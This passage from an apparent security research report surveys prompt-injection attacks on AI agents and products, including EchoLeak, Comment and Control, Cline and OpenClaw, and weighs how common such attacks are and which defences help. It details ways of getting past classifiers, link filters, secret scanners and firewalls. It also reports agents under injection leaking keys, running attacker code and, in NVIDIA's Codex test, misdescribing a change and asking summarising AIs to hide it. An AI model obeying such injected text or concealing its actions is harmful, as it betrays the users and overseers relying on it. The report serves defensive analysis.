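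| January–February 2026 | Cline's issue-handling agent | Closed | Title of a GitHub issue | Command line and shared build files | Someone published an unauthorised version of Cline | Confirmed victim |
| February 2026 | Chat assistants opened by "Ask AI" buttons | Closed | Prompt hidden in a link | The assistant's memory | Companies tried to get themselves saved as trusted sources | Malicious attempt |
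| March 2026 | MS-Agent | Operator's choice | Chat or outside content | Command line | An attacker's commands could run | Demonstration |
| April 2026 | Three GitHub agents (Comment and Control) | Closed | Titles, issues and comments | Command line and stored keys | Agents published their own keys | Demonstration |
| 2026 | Grafana's AI assistant (GrafanaGhost) | Not published | Log entries | Business data in Grafana | Data could leave through an image address; vendor disputes how easily | Demonstration |
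| 2026 | Manus | Not published | Email | Running code | Harmless code ran on the agent's server | Demonstration |
| June 2026 | OpenClaw | Operator's choice | Shared contact; plain email | Command line, mailbox | Code ran; the agent forwarded fake keys and customer data | Demonstration |

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) also grades attacks by the strength of their evidence. EchoLeak worked on a real service, but the paper ranks it below the Amazon Q release because nobody is known to have used it against customers. The paper's top grade covers both failed malicious releases and real thefts, which the table separates.

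### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider take data from a company's files by sending one email to an employee. Aim Security discovered it. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, documents and messages. The attacker's email took effect when the employee asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve it. Copilot then put private information into the address of an image in its answer, and the employee's program sent that information to the attacker when it tried to load the image.

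*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three safeguards that should have prevented this. A classifier checked for injected instructions, but the attacker had worded the email as a request to its human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. Copilot's chat window loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from any other address. The email also instructed Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

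Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack works only if the employee uses Copilot, but anyone who has it will eventually do so.

Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and disclosed the flaw in June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to Matsuoka. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, but the only known data theft took place in Aim Security's own test.

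The AI assistant in Superhuman, an email program, had a similar weakness. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an email that made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's Google Form. The attack worked because Superhuman allowed images from a Google address that also hosts forms, and the form stored any data included in the image request. The company treated the report as a high priority and fixed the flaw.

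### Comment and Control

GitHub, where many developers keep their code, can start automated jobs when somebody reports a problem (an issue) or proposes a change (a pull request). Some projects run an AI agent in these jobs. The agent runs on a machine that holds the project's keys, and it reads text written by strangers.

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan showed that text containing an attacker's instructions could make three widely used agents reveal credentials. In an account republished in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), Guan calls the attack "Comment and Control" because the instructions and the stolen credentials both travel through GitHub.

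Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security flaws, copied the title of each pull request into its prompt. It could also run commands and read every key on the machine. Guan wrote a title instructing it to list the running programs and their settings. The agent did so and posted an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token under the pull request as a "security finding". Google's Gemini CLI Action, which handles issues, posted its own Gemini key in a public comment.

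GitHub's Copilot Agent had more protection. A person has to assign an issue to it, so Guan put the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, leaving only a harmless request visible. GitHub had removed the keys from the agent's command line, but the agent could still find them by inspecting other programs on the machine. A scanner checked for keys in anything the agent was about to publish, but it did not recognise them after the agent encoded them. A firewall restricted outgoing connections, but it had to allow GitHub, where the agent published the encoded keys in a pull request. Guan recovered four credentials this way.

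Guan does not name any real victims, and not every project with such an agent is vulnerable. By default, GitHub withholds a project's keys from jobs started by an outsider's pull request, so an attack through such a pull request works only if the project has changed that setting.

All three companies confirmed the findings and paid small rewards. Anthropic paid $100, rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 and blocked the one command Guan had used. It also said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub first closed the report because it could not reproduce the attack. It later paid $500 and called the problem a known limitation of its architecture.

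Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's system prompt, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan told SecurityWeek that the agent kept the same tools. Guan also considers Anthropic's fix incomplete because other commands can read the same keys, but did not try a full attack on the fixed version.

### GrafanaGhost and Manus

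Companies use the open-source program Grafana to display charts and logs from their business systems, and its AI assistant can read that data. SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* describes an attack by Noma Security, which sells AI security products. Instructions in a log entry made the assistant add an outside image to its answer, with company data in the image's address. Grafana normally blocks such images, but a faulty check let this one through.

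Grafana Labs patched the flaw quickly and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. It disputes Noma's claim that the attack needed no help from the user. Its security chief, Joe McManus, said the user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the instructions in the logs, even after the assistant had warned about them. Noma replied that the attack took fewer than two steps and triggered no warning, according to a summary on daily.dev.

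CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* follows Noma's account, but neither article reports an independent test. If Grafana Labs is right, the faulty image check was a real bug, but the injection would rarely have worked.

Manus is an agent that carries out tasks on its own cloud machines. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the security company Salt Labs connected it to a Gmail account and sent emails with hidden instructions. Manus detected the first attempts and warned the user. Salt Labs then disguised a short program as a string of odd characters. Manus ran the program while trying to decode the string and warned the user only afterwards.

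The test proves that an email could run code on Manus's server, but the program was harmless, so the test does not establish what an attacker could have stolen. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works.

Manus had failed in a similar way before. In Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, injected text made the agent open its internal development server to the internet and send the attacker the address and password. The tool that opened the server did not require human approval.

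### What carries over to open models

The best-documented cases involve closed commercial products. Researchers have good reason to test these products first because many people use them and their makers often pay for vulnerability reports. None of the cases in the table involves an outsider hijacking an open-weight model in a company's workflow.

Much of the evidence still applies to open models, because the attackers exploited the software around the model as well as the model itself. If the plumbing parts distributor put an open-weight model in a chat window that loaded outside images, the window could leak supplier data just as Copilot's did. The distributor would probably also have less protection, because EchoLeak had to get past a classifier, a link filter and an image rule, and none of these comes with a downloaded model.

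The cases do not show how often an open model would follow the same instructions. Patching would also be harder for the distributor than these cases suggest, because Microsoft could fix Copilot for everyone at once.

### OpenClaw, MS-Agent and AgenticMail

OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose skill registry attackers filled with malware, also has flaws in how it handles messages. The security company Imperva found that OpenClaw put shared contacts and map locations into the prompt as ordinary text, without marking them as untrusted as it did with web page content. In Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, instructions hidden from the victim in such messages made the agent run an attacker's code. Imperva warns that OpenClaw's default memory could let one widely shared message compromise many users, but does not report that this has happened.

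OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.23. At about the same time, another company, Varonis, found a weakness that a patch cannot fix, according to The Hacker News (2026). Varonis gave a test agent a mailbox of invented business data. One plain email got the agent to forward fake Amazon cloud keys and a fake customer list to an outside address, The Hacker News reports. This resembles ordinary phishing more than a hidden injection, because the agent acted on a false request, as the distributor's agent might act on a forged announcement of a new bank account.

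Both attacks may be as informative about closed models as about OpenClaw. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), which summarises other firms' research, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 among the affected products. This weakly suggests that the researchers ran OpenClaw with closed models.

Two other OpenClaw flaws involve Slack. Up to version 2026.2.2, the agent could copy a Slack channel's description into its system prompt, the part of the input that models are trained to trust most. The title of OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) calls this remote code execution, but the entry gives it a severity score of only 3.7. An attacker would first need an account in the company's Slack workspace, and other conditions would also have to be met.

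The second flaw, CVE-2026-41358, was that OpenClaw did not apply the operator's list of approved senders to earlier messages in a conversation. As Wiz explains, someone not on the list could post instructions in a thread and wait for an approved colleague to reply. OpenClaw would then read the whole thread, including the instructions.

MS-Agent is an open-source toolkit from the Chinese model hub ModelScope for building autonomous agents. Its shell tool runs commands on the agent's machine. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) warns that text from a chat or an outside document can lead the agent to run an attacker's commands through this tool. The flaw, CVE-2026-2256, affects versions up to 1.6.0rc1.

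CERT/CC had received neither a patch nor a statement from MS-Agent's developers when it published the warning on 2 March 2026. The next day, the GCVE record (2026) listed a working demonstration but no attacks. At that point, a company using MS-Agent could protect itself only by removing the command tool, isolating the machine or keeping outside text away from the agent.

The flaw closest to the distributor's situation is in AgenticMail, a package that connects agents to email. According to GitLab's *GHSA-fq4x-789w-jg5h* (2026), any outside email to a certain inbox could restart the operator's Claude Code session with its permission checks turned off. AgenticMail also put the email's sender, subject and opening lines into the prompt, so an attacker could write instructions for an agent that was free to run commands. Another part of the package did check that an email came from the operator,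 so the developers had apparently recognised the danger but overlooked it here.

### When the attacker already controls a dependency

A developer can leave instructions for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of OpenAI's coding agent Codex by NVIDIA's security testers. They wrote a malicious code library that replaced this file when it detected Codex. When the testers asked Codex to change a greeting in a small program, it instead added a five-minute delay and submitted the change with a description that mentioned only the greeting. It also added a comment asking any AI that summarised the change to leave out the delay.

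OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. A malicious library already runs code on the machine, so it can steal files or keys without using the agent. This reasoning is sound about what the attacker can reach, but Codex also submitted the change under a false description, and the delay would have remained in the program even after the developer removed the library. NVIDIA recommends its own security tools for agents, so it benefits from drawing attention to this kind of attack.

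In August 2025, attackers put malware into packages of Nx, a popular set of developer tools. Matsuoka describes how the malware searched victims' computers for coding agents (the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q). It started them with approval steps turned off and tried to use them to find sensitive files. The attackers published the stolen credentials in repositories under the victims' own accounts.

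The table omits the Nx incident because the malware prompted the agents directly instead of hiding instructions in content they were reading. The incident had victims, but most of the harm came from the malware's own ability to run code, which supports OpenAI's argument.

### Malicious attempts on real users

In July 2025, someone used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add instructions to the Amazon Q extension for VS Code, a widely used code editor. The instructions were for the agent to delete the user's local files and cloud resources. Amazon unknowingly released them in version 1.84.0.

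According to Matsuoka, a mistake in the attacker's code stopped it from running. Amazon revoked the token and released a clean version, 1.85.0. The incident was a supply-chain attack that delivered a prompt injection, and users escaped harm by luck.

Other attempts are commercial. Some company websites have "Ask AI" buttons that open a chat assistant with a question already filled in. The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection* describes buttons that also instruct the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In February 2026, Microsoft identified 31 companies in 14 industries that did this, with more than 50 different prompts. It isn't known whether the prompts influenced anybody's purchases. If the distributor's buyer clicked such a button, however, the assistant might favour that company in later comparisons of suppliers.

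The same page reports several attempts to spread instructions between agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The attempts were found in archived posts, and none had succeeded. Researchers from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL had shown in a simulation that such instructions could spread through the files where agents keep notes. If Wiz's reconstruction is right, the blind injections it reported on its decoys would also count as malicious attempts.

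### The compromise of Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an AI agent that used the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 to answer new issues on their GitHub project. Anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands on its machine.

Security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* how an attacker could use an issue's title to reach well beyond this agent. The title went straight into the prompt, so an attacker could write a title that told the agent to install a package from the attacker's copy of the project. Installing the package ran the attacker's code. Khan tested this on a copy of Cline's repository, and the agent followed the instruction every time.

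The agent could only read Cline's code and write in its issues. But automated jobs in a GitHub project share a cache, a store of files that they reuse to save time. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then store altered files under the same names. The job that published Cline's nightly test version would load the altered files and run the attacker's code. That job's publishing tokens also worked for ordinary releases.

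Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026. He sent several more messages, including one to the chief executive, but nobody dealt with the report. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

Cline also began replacing its publishing tokens. According to the company's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the public index of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. The management page they checked showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one. On 10 February, Khan passed on an anonymous message from someone who claimed to have working tokens. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all.

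On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It was identical to the previous version except that it installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline replaced it about eight hours later. The VS Code extension, which most of Khan's warnings were about, was unaffected.

### How strong the evidence for the Cline chain is

Rizwan confirms the flaw, the exposed token and the unauthorised release, and describes how an attacker could have used the issue title to obtain the token. He does not trace the actual theft. When Khan first published, he was also unsure how an intruder had got in.

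*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) provides the missing evidence. In a public archive of GitHub activity, Bargury found a deleted issue that someone had opened on Cline's project on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's publication. Its title contained an injection closely modelled on Khan's tests, which Khan had run in a public repository where the attacker could have found them. Khan had also noticed failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February that are typical of a tampered cache.

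Prompt injection is by far the most likely explanation for how the attacker got in, although no published log records the token leaving Cline's systems. Someone attempted the injection, signs of tampering followed within days, and someone later published the release using a token that this route exposed.

Bargury thinks the attacker's account belonged to a bug hunter rather than a criminal, because the added program was harmless and the same account had just tested a repository that another company, New Relic, had set up for bug hunters. Cline and its users still count as victims, because Cline had not authorised the release.

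LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, which is not the same as 4,000 machines. A researcher at Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. However, a criminal could have used the same token to send malware to those users.

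Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to hijack in the Gray Swan competition, but it complied in all of Khan's tests, perhaps because installing a package is a normal step for a coding agent.

Cline has removed the agent and says that similar automation in future will not have command-line access. Jobs that hold publishing tokens no longer use the cache, and Cline has replaced its permanent npm tokens with proof of identity that GitHub issues for each release. Staff must also test that revoked credentials no longer work. Aqua Security and LiteLLM made similar mistakes with old credentials later in the year.

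### How vendors respond to reports

Vendors disagree about whether a successful injection is a flaw in their product. Microsoft assigned EchoLeak a CVE and rated it critical, while GitHub described the theft of four credentials from its agent as a design limitation. In November 2025, Google listed data theft and code execution through injections as "known issues" in Antigravity, its coding tool. According to Willison, Google was working on fixes, but reports of these problems did not qualify for a bounty.

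The Hacker News reported a wide range of responses in the second half of 2026.

| Product | What researchers showed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Kiro, a coding tool | Hidden text on a web page rewrote the tool's settings and ran code | Patch and CVE-2026-10591 |
| Copilot for Word | Hidden text changed figures in a report and copied itself into the new file | Two mitigations; a reworded attack still worked 144 days after the report |
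| Atlassian Rovo, a workplace assistant | Instructions in a file or a link sent internal data to an outside server | The link route closed; no fix confirmed for the file route as of 5 August |
| Microsoft Copilot Personal | One click on a link could take data from connected apps | Patch and CVE-2026-24301, about eight months after the report |
| Grok, xAI's chatbot | A web page obtained the user's name, rough location and current prompts | No patch or CVE as of 20 August |
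| Meta Muse, a personal agent | A web page extracted private chats and stored memories | All the reported weaknesses fixed by the time of publication |

The researchers reported no attacks on real users of Copilot Personal, Grok or Muse. The demonstrations varied in reliability. Adversa AI said its attack on Grok had succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts since June.

Fixes for prompt injection can be hard to judge, as Microsoft's changes to Copilot for Word show. Microsoft first blocked the wording that Håkon Måløy had reported, then moved the product to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy changed the instructions, and the full attack worked again on GPT-5.6. A patch for an ordinary bug usually removes the faulty code, but after both changes Copilot still read instructions and document text together.

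A vendor can fix a hosted product without publishing anything, but a company that self-hosts an agent depends on advisories to learn that it needs an update. CVEs work well for specific mistakes such as OpenClaw's incomplete sender check, but they do not cover a model's general tendency to follow instructions in text it reads. Varonis's email attack on OpenClaw involved no flaw that an update could fix. If the distributor relied only on CVE and KEV lists, it would miss some of the ways outsiders could hijack its agent.

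Cline left Khan's report unanswered for more than five weeks, and the attacker opened the malicious issue during that time.

### The pattern across the cases

In most cases, the attacker needed only a normal way to send text to the company. An email address was enough for the EchoLeak, Manus and AgenticMail attacks, and a free GitHub account was enough for the Cline attack. The Slack attacks on OpenClaw required access to the company's workspace, and NVIDIA's attack on Codex required a compromised library.

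Many of the agents could do much more than their jobs required. Cline's agent sorted bug reports but could run any command, and Anthropic's security reviewer had access to keys it did not need for reading code. Copilot, however, needs an employee's files to answer the employee's questions, so Microsoft could not simply remove that access. The danger came from putting a stranger's email into the same prompt as those files.

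The missing or incomplete checks fall into four groups.

| Check | Cases in which it was missing or incomplete |
|---|---|
| Confirm who wrote the text before the agent acts on it | AgenticMail; OpenClaw's Slack threads |
| Restrict tools while the agent reads outside text | Cline; MS-Agent; Anthropic's and Google's GitHub agents |
| Control every route by which data can leave | EchoLeak; Superhuman; Grafana; GitHub's Copilot Agent |
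| Get approval before a risky action | Manus; AWS Kiro; Varonis's test of OpenClaw |

Several products had the right kind of check but applied it to only some attack routes. Copilot filtered one way of writing links but not another, and OpenClaw checked the sender of a new message but not the senders of older messages in the thread. Manus recognised the malicious email only after running the code.

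The distributor's invoice agent has none of these four checks.

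## How common prompt injection attacks are

No public count shows how likely a company like the plumbing parts distributor is to have its agent hijacked in a given year. The published figures measure four different things, which people often confuse when they repeat them.

| What a figure may count | Example | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious text | A web page tells any agent that reads it to send money | Anyone who scans the web |
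| Attempts | An invoice with a hidden instruction reaches the accounts address | The company, if it searches its incoming mail |
| Hijackings | The agent changes a supplier's bank account because of that instruction | The company, if it records and reviews tool calls |
| Incidents with loss | The Friday payment goes to the attacker | The company and the unpaid supplier, often weeks later |

A large number in one row does not imply a large number in the next. Thousands of pages may contain injected instructions that no agent reads, and a thousand attempts can come from one page that a thousand agents read.

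### Google's scan of the public web

In April 2026, Google published the broadest measurement of malicious text. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, mostly from the English-speaking web. They first looked for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". They then used Google's Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the early matches were harmless, because security articles quote injections to explain them.

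Many of the remaining passages were pranks, such as hidden instructions for an assistant to change its tone. Others gave AI summarisers extra context, promoted a business or tried to keep agents away. One lured agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google labelled as malicious only the passages that tried to steal data or destroy files.

That malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the number of pages in either month, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google also did not say whether it compared the number of detections or their share of all pages. If it compared numbers, a larger archive in February could explain some or all of the increase.

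The malicious passages were mostly crude. Google found few attempts at data theft, and the example it shows is a website author's experiment. Other passages were meant to make agents delete all the files on a user's machine, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. Google saw little use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them at scale.

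The method may have made attackers look less skilled than they are. Searching for famous phrases mainly finds people who use them, and Google acknowledges that it may have missed unusual wording. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email, so the scan gives no information about the distributor's inbox, where a forged invoice would arrive.

### Unit 42's cases and Forcepoint's payloads

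Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes individual pages in more detail. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that block such pages. The report's best evidence of criminal intent is a scam advertisement for "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 injection attempts, many of them hidden, meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working against a deployed reviewing system.

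Unit 42 then presents twelve more cases. Four try to make an agent spend money on a subscription, a donation, a pair of running shoes or a $5,000 PayPal transfer. Another tells an agent to output the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 rates eight of the twelve as high or critical in severity, but it bases the rating on what the text tells an agent to do, not on how likely the attack is to work. A hidden comment telling an agent to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent with a database ever reads it.

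In Unit 42's wider data, the most common aims were making an AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 gives no total for this data, so readers cannot convert the shares into numbers of attacks. The shares are also hard to compare with Google's results, because Unit 42 counts hidden text that demands a glowing review of a spa as a medium-severity attack, whereas Google does not class promotional text as malicious.

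Forcepoint, another seller of security products, used similar trigger phrases to find its examples. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents them as active attacks, but several look like jokes. One is a request for a poem about corn, another is an instruction to insert the word "cows" into summaries, and a third is labelled "AI funnies". An injection that demands an API key may come from a hacking exercise, because it also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in such exercises. Sewani writes that "a real-world action executes" in every case, but does not describe any agent that obeyed.

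The $5,000 PayPal request appears in both companies' lists, so adding twelve cases to ten payloads counts it twice.

According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint thinks that identical templates on several sites point to organised tools. Copying is a simpler explanation, since anyone can paste text from another site. Unit 42 found the PayPal request on two sites with similar names, which probably belong to the same person. Google found somewhat better evidence of tooling in a long promotional prompt, apparently written by automated marketing software, but that software would be for advertisers rather than thieves.

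### OWASP's incident roundups

OWASP regularly publishes roundups of incidents. Its roundup for the first quarter of 2026, which covers 1 January to 11 April, lists eight incidents, only one of which had a CVE. OWASP (2026) cautions that the list is not exhaustive.

SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes three of those eight incidents, and in its account none of the three began with a prompt injection. In one, attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help them break into Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. In another, which had no reported victim, researchers showed that an agent on Google's Vertex AI platform could misuse its default permissions to reach sensitive data. The third was the breach of Mercor through the malicious LiteLLM packages.

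These roundups have long mixed research with attacks. OWASP (2025) said its list for the second quarter of 2025 included both documented exploits and research. The list also covered a deepfake voice scam and Sony Music's removal of AI-generated songs.

The latest roundups cannot show a trend in attacks either, because their editors choose which cases to include. OWASP chose six cases for the second quarter of 2026, and its July to September edition again contains "selected" incidents and disclosures. A change from eight cases to six therefore doesn't measure a change in the number of attacks.

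### Why flaw databases miss prompt injection

CVEs cover specific flaws in products, but if the distributor's agent obeyed a forged invoice, every program in the workflow might be working as designed. The mistake would be the distributor's decision to let an agent that reads strangers' email change bank account details, and databases of product flaws don't record such decisions. SC Media reports the same pattern in OWASP's first-quarter cases, many of which came from misconfiguration, excessive permissions and poor design.

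Vendors' policies keep more cases out of the CVE record. GitHub classed the theft of keys from its agent as a known limitation, and a company that repairs a hosted product on its own servers may see no need for a CVE. Some injections get a CVE under another description. The MS-Agent entry, for example, concerns a shell tool that fails to sanitize commands, so a search for "prompt injection" could miss it.

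These gaps affect the largest collection of incident data so far. OWASP gathered 7,714 records for the August 2026 edition of its Top 10 risks for language model applications. ReversingLabs reports that they came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and that 6,639 had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the records determined a quarter of each risk's ranking and a vote by practitioners the rest.

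Prompt injection came first in that vote, but it would not have reached the top ten on incident records alone. According to OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, fewer successful attacks reach public databases because security teams "fight injection hard". Invicti, which sells security testing, goes further and says the low count means the defences are working.

The low count of prompt injections in these records could result from effective defences, but also from a lack of attackers, victims who notice nothing, or databases that were never designed to record injections. Defences were weak in many published tests, so it is doubtful that they fully explain the low count. It is safer to conclude that these records are a poor measure of how common prompt injection is.

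### The 73% and $2.3 billion figures

No known publication provides the evidence needed for the often-repeated figure that 73% of AI deployments were vulnerable to prompt injection. Such a figure would require a sample of companies' systems, a description of how the researchers chose them and a standard test applied to each. OWASP's 2025 Top 10, which some articles credit, could not have produced it. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP based every edition before 2026 on practitioners' judgement, and the 2026 data count incidents, not deployments.

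Even if the figure were sound, it would be weak evidence of how common attacks are, because the share of systems counted as vulnerable depends heavily on how many attempts the testers make.

The claim that prompt injection caused losses of $2.3 billion in 2025 has even less support. No known study names the victims, adds up their losses or explains how it separated injection from ordinary fraud and stolen passwords. The claim also conflicts with the view of specialists at Unit 42, who wrote in March 2026 that real-world cases to date had largely been low-impact or anecdotal, even though their parent company would benefit from evidence of large losses. Billions of dollars in losses could in theory have gone unnoticed, but the $2.3 billion figure would then have no data behind it.

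Neither figure is suitable for a risk assessment or a budget request.

### Why the true number could be higher or lower

Many hijackings probably go unnoticed, because a hijacked agent still acts under its own login. Even if a supplier's complaint revealed a false payment, the distributor might report the loss to its bank as invoice fraud, without anyone checking the PDF for white text. Companies that do find an injection may keep it quiet. The public record therefore undercounts these attacks.

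Other practices make the incident count too large. The September 2026 entries in PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* include a flaw in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry that could have given an attacker extra privileges. Microsoft fixed it without customers having to do anything, and the entry mentions no attack. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index, holds more than 7,000 entries, compared with OWASP's six or eight cases a quarter. The difference shows how much the total depends on the definition of an incident.

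Findings also become exaggerated when others retell them. Unit 42 reported web pages containing malicious instructions. AgentGuard's *Web-based indirect prompt injection in agent browsing*, an advisory for subscribers to a security product, cites that research as evidence that agents asked to summarise an article had sent out their users' data. The advisory gives no new evidence that the attacks succeeded.

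Most companies that publish these counts sell protection, so they benefit from high numbers and alarming severity ratings. Google's incentives are more mixed, because it sells agents that read the web and so has a reason to describe the attacks as primitive. Google explains its method, which makes its results easier to assess than the others, but nobody can check the 32% without the underlying numbers.

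The biases affect different rows of the table at the start, so they do not cancel out. Researchers and vendors mainly inflate the counts of malicious text and attempts, while unreported incidents and poor logging mainly lower the counts of hijackings and losses. The public evidence therefore shows that people are planting injections, but it is far too weak to estimate how much money companies lose to them.

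### What a usable incident rate would need

The 7,714 records don't give an incident rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how much outside text they read. Ten hijackings among 100 agents would be far more alarming than ten among 10 million.

For the distributor, the expected number of losses in a year is

messages read × share containing an injection × share of those that hijack the agent × share of hijackings that cause a loss.

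Suppose the agent reads 20,000 emails a year, one in 10,000 contains an injection, 5% of injections succeed, and half of the successful ones lead to a false payment. These invented figures give two attempts a year and one false payment every 20 years. If one email in 1,000 contained an injection, there would be one false payment every two years. Laboratory tests give rough success rates, but no published field study has measured the share of business email that contains an injection. Google's scan covered web pages, so even its full numbers would not provide that share.

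The right denominator for an incident rate also depends on its purpose. A company estimating its own exposure could use incidents per message read, while an insurer would want incidents per agent per year, with separate rates for agents that can move money and agents that only summarise text. Both would need a fixed definition of a hijacking that excludes authorised tests.

A group of companies could start with a modest study, such as tracking 300 similar agents for a year. If none were hijacked, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number observed) would put the true rate below about 1% a year with 95% confidence, assuming the agents' outcomes were independent. The companies would have to inspect what the agents actually did, because the study would otherwise miss hijackings that nobody had noticed.

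## Which defences limit the damage

A company needs to secure its workflow builder and also limit the tools its agent can use. At the plumbing parts distributor, a login and timely patching keep strangers out of the builder but don't protect against a forged invoice sent to the accounts mailbox. Tool limits reduce the damage if the agent is hijacked, although an intruder who copies the database password from the builder can bypass them.

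### Closing the ordinary ways in

Six routine controls would have stopped or limited many of the 2026 break-ins. An administrator can apply all of them without knowing how language models work.

| Control | Where it would have helped | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An inventory of AI software, with an owner for each item | Forgotten Langflow prototypes; models that arrived inside other products | Everything, until somebody acts on the list |
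| A private network address | Open Ollama servers; attacks from the internet on Langflow and LiteLLM | Phishing, and programs that have to be public |
| Logins, and no default keys | Gateways that accepted LiteLLM's default master key | Flaws that bypass the login, such as LiteLLM's made-up-token flaw |
| Fast patching | A Langflow flaw that attackers still used a year after its disclosure | Flaws without a fix, apparently including the one used against NEAR AI |
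| Fixed dependency versions | The malicious LiteLLM packages of March 2026 | A poisoned version that the company chooses to install |
| Prompt revocation of leaked keys | Trivy, Cline and LiteLLM's October compromise | Whatever a thief did before the revocation |

Installing patches quickly conflicts with keeping software at a fixed version, which protects against malicious updates like the poisoned LiteLLM releases. Waiting a day or two before routine updates would have avoided those releases, but a security fix for an exposed server cannot wait that long. Moving the server to a private network eases the conflict because strangers can no longer reach the flaw while the company checks the new version.

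Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports similar advice from CISA, which has responded to numerous intrusions by attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks". These are programs, such as ARTEX and HexStrike, in which AI agents carry out much of a break-in. CISA recommends exposing less to the internet, patching, using phishing-resistant logins, granting minimal permissions and dividing networks into segments. It warns that none of these measures is enough alone.

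Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues in the same article that obscurity no longer protects a small company. Skilled human attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, but agents can search anyone's old servers and published code. Roth wants companies to justify every open port, plug-in and long-lived key they keep. The distributor could start by switching off the builder's code boxes and deleting gateway keys for providers it no longer uses.

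The UK's NCSC also recommends tripwires, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. One example is a honeytoken, a fake credential that no legitimate user would touch. Intruders on Langflow servers usually copied the environment variables early, so a fake cloud key stored there could raise an alarm as soon as someone tried it.

### Whether good practice would stop these attacks

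The NCSC's blog post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is about attacks that use these frameworks. According to CyberScoop, the agency judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers mostly used default or leaked credentials, weak programming interfaces and configuration mistakes.

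The agency's annual figures fit this account. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began when attackers exploited a public application, sent a phishing message, misused a valid account or exploited a remote service.

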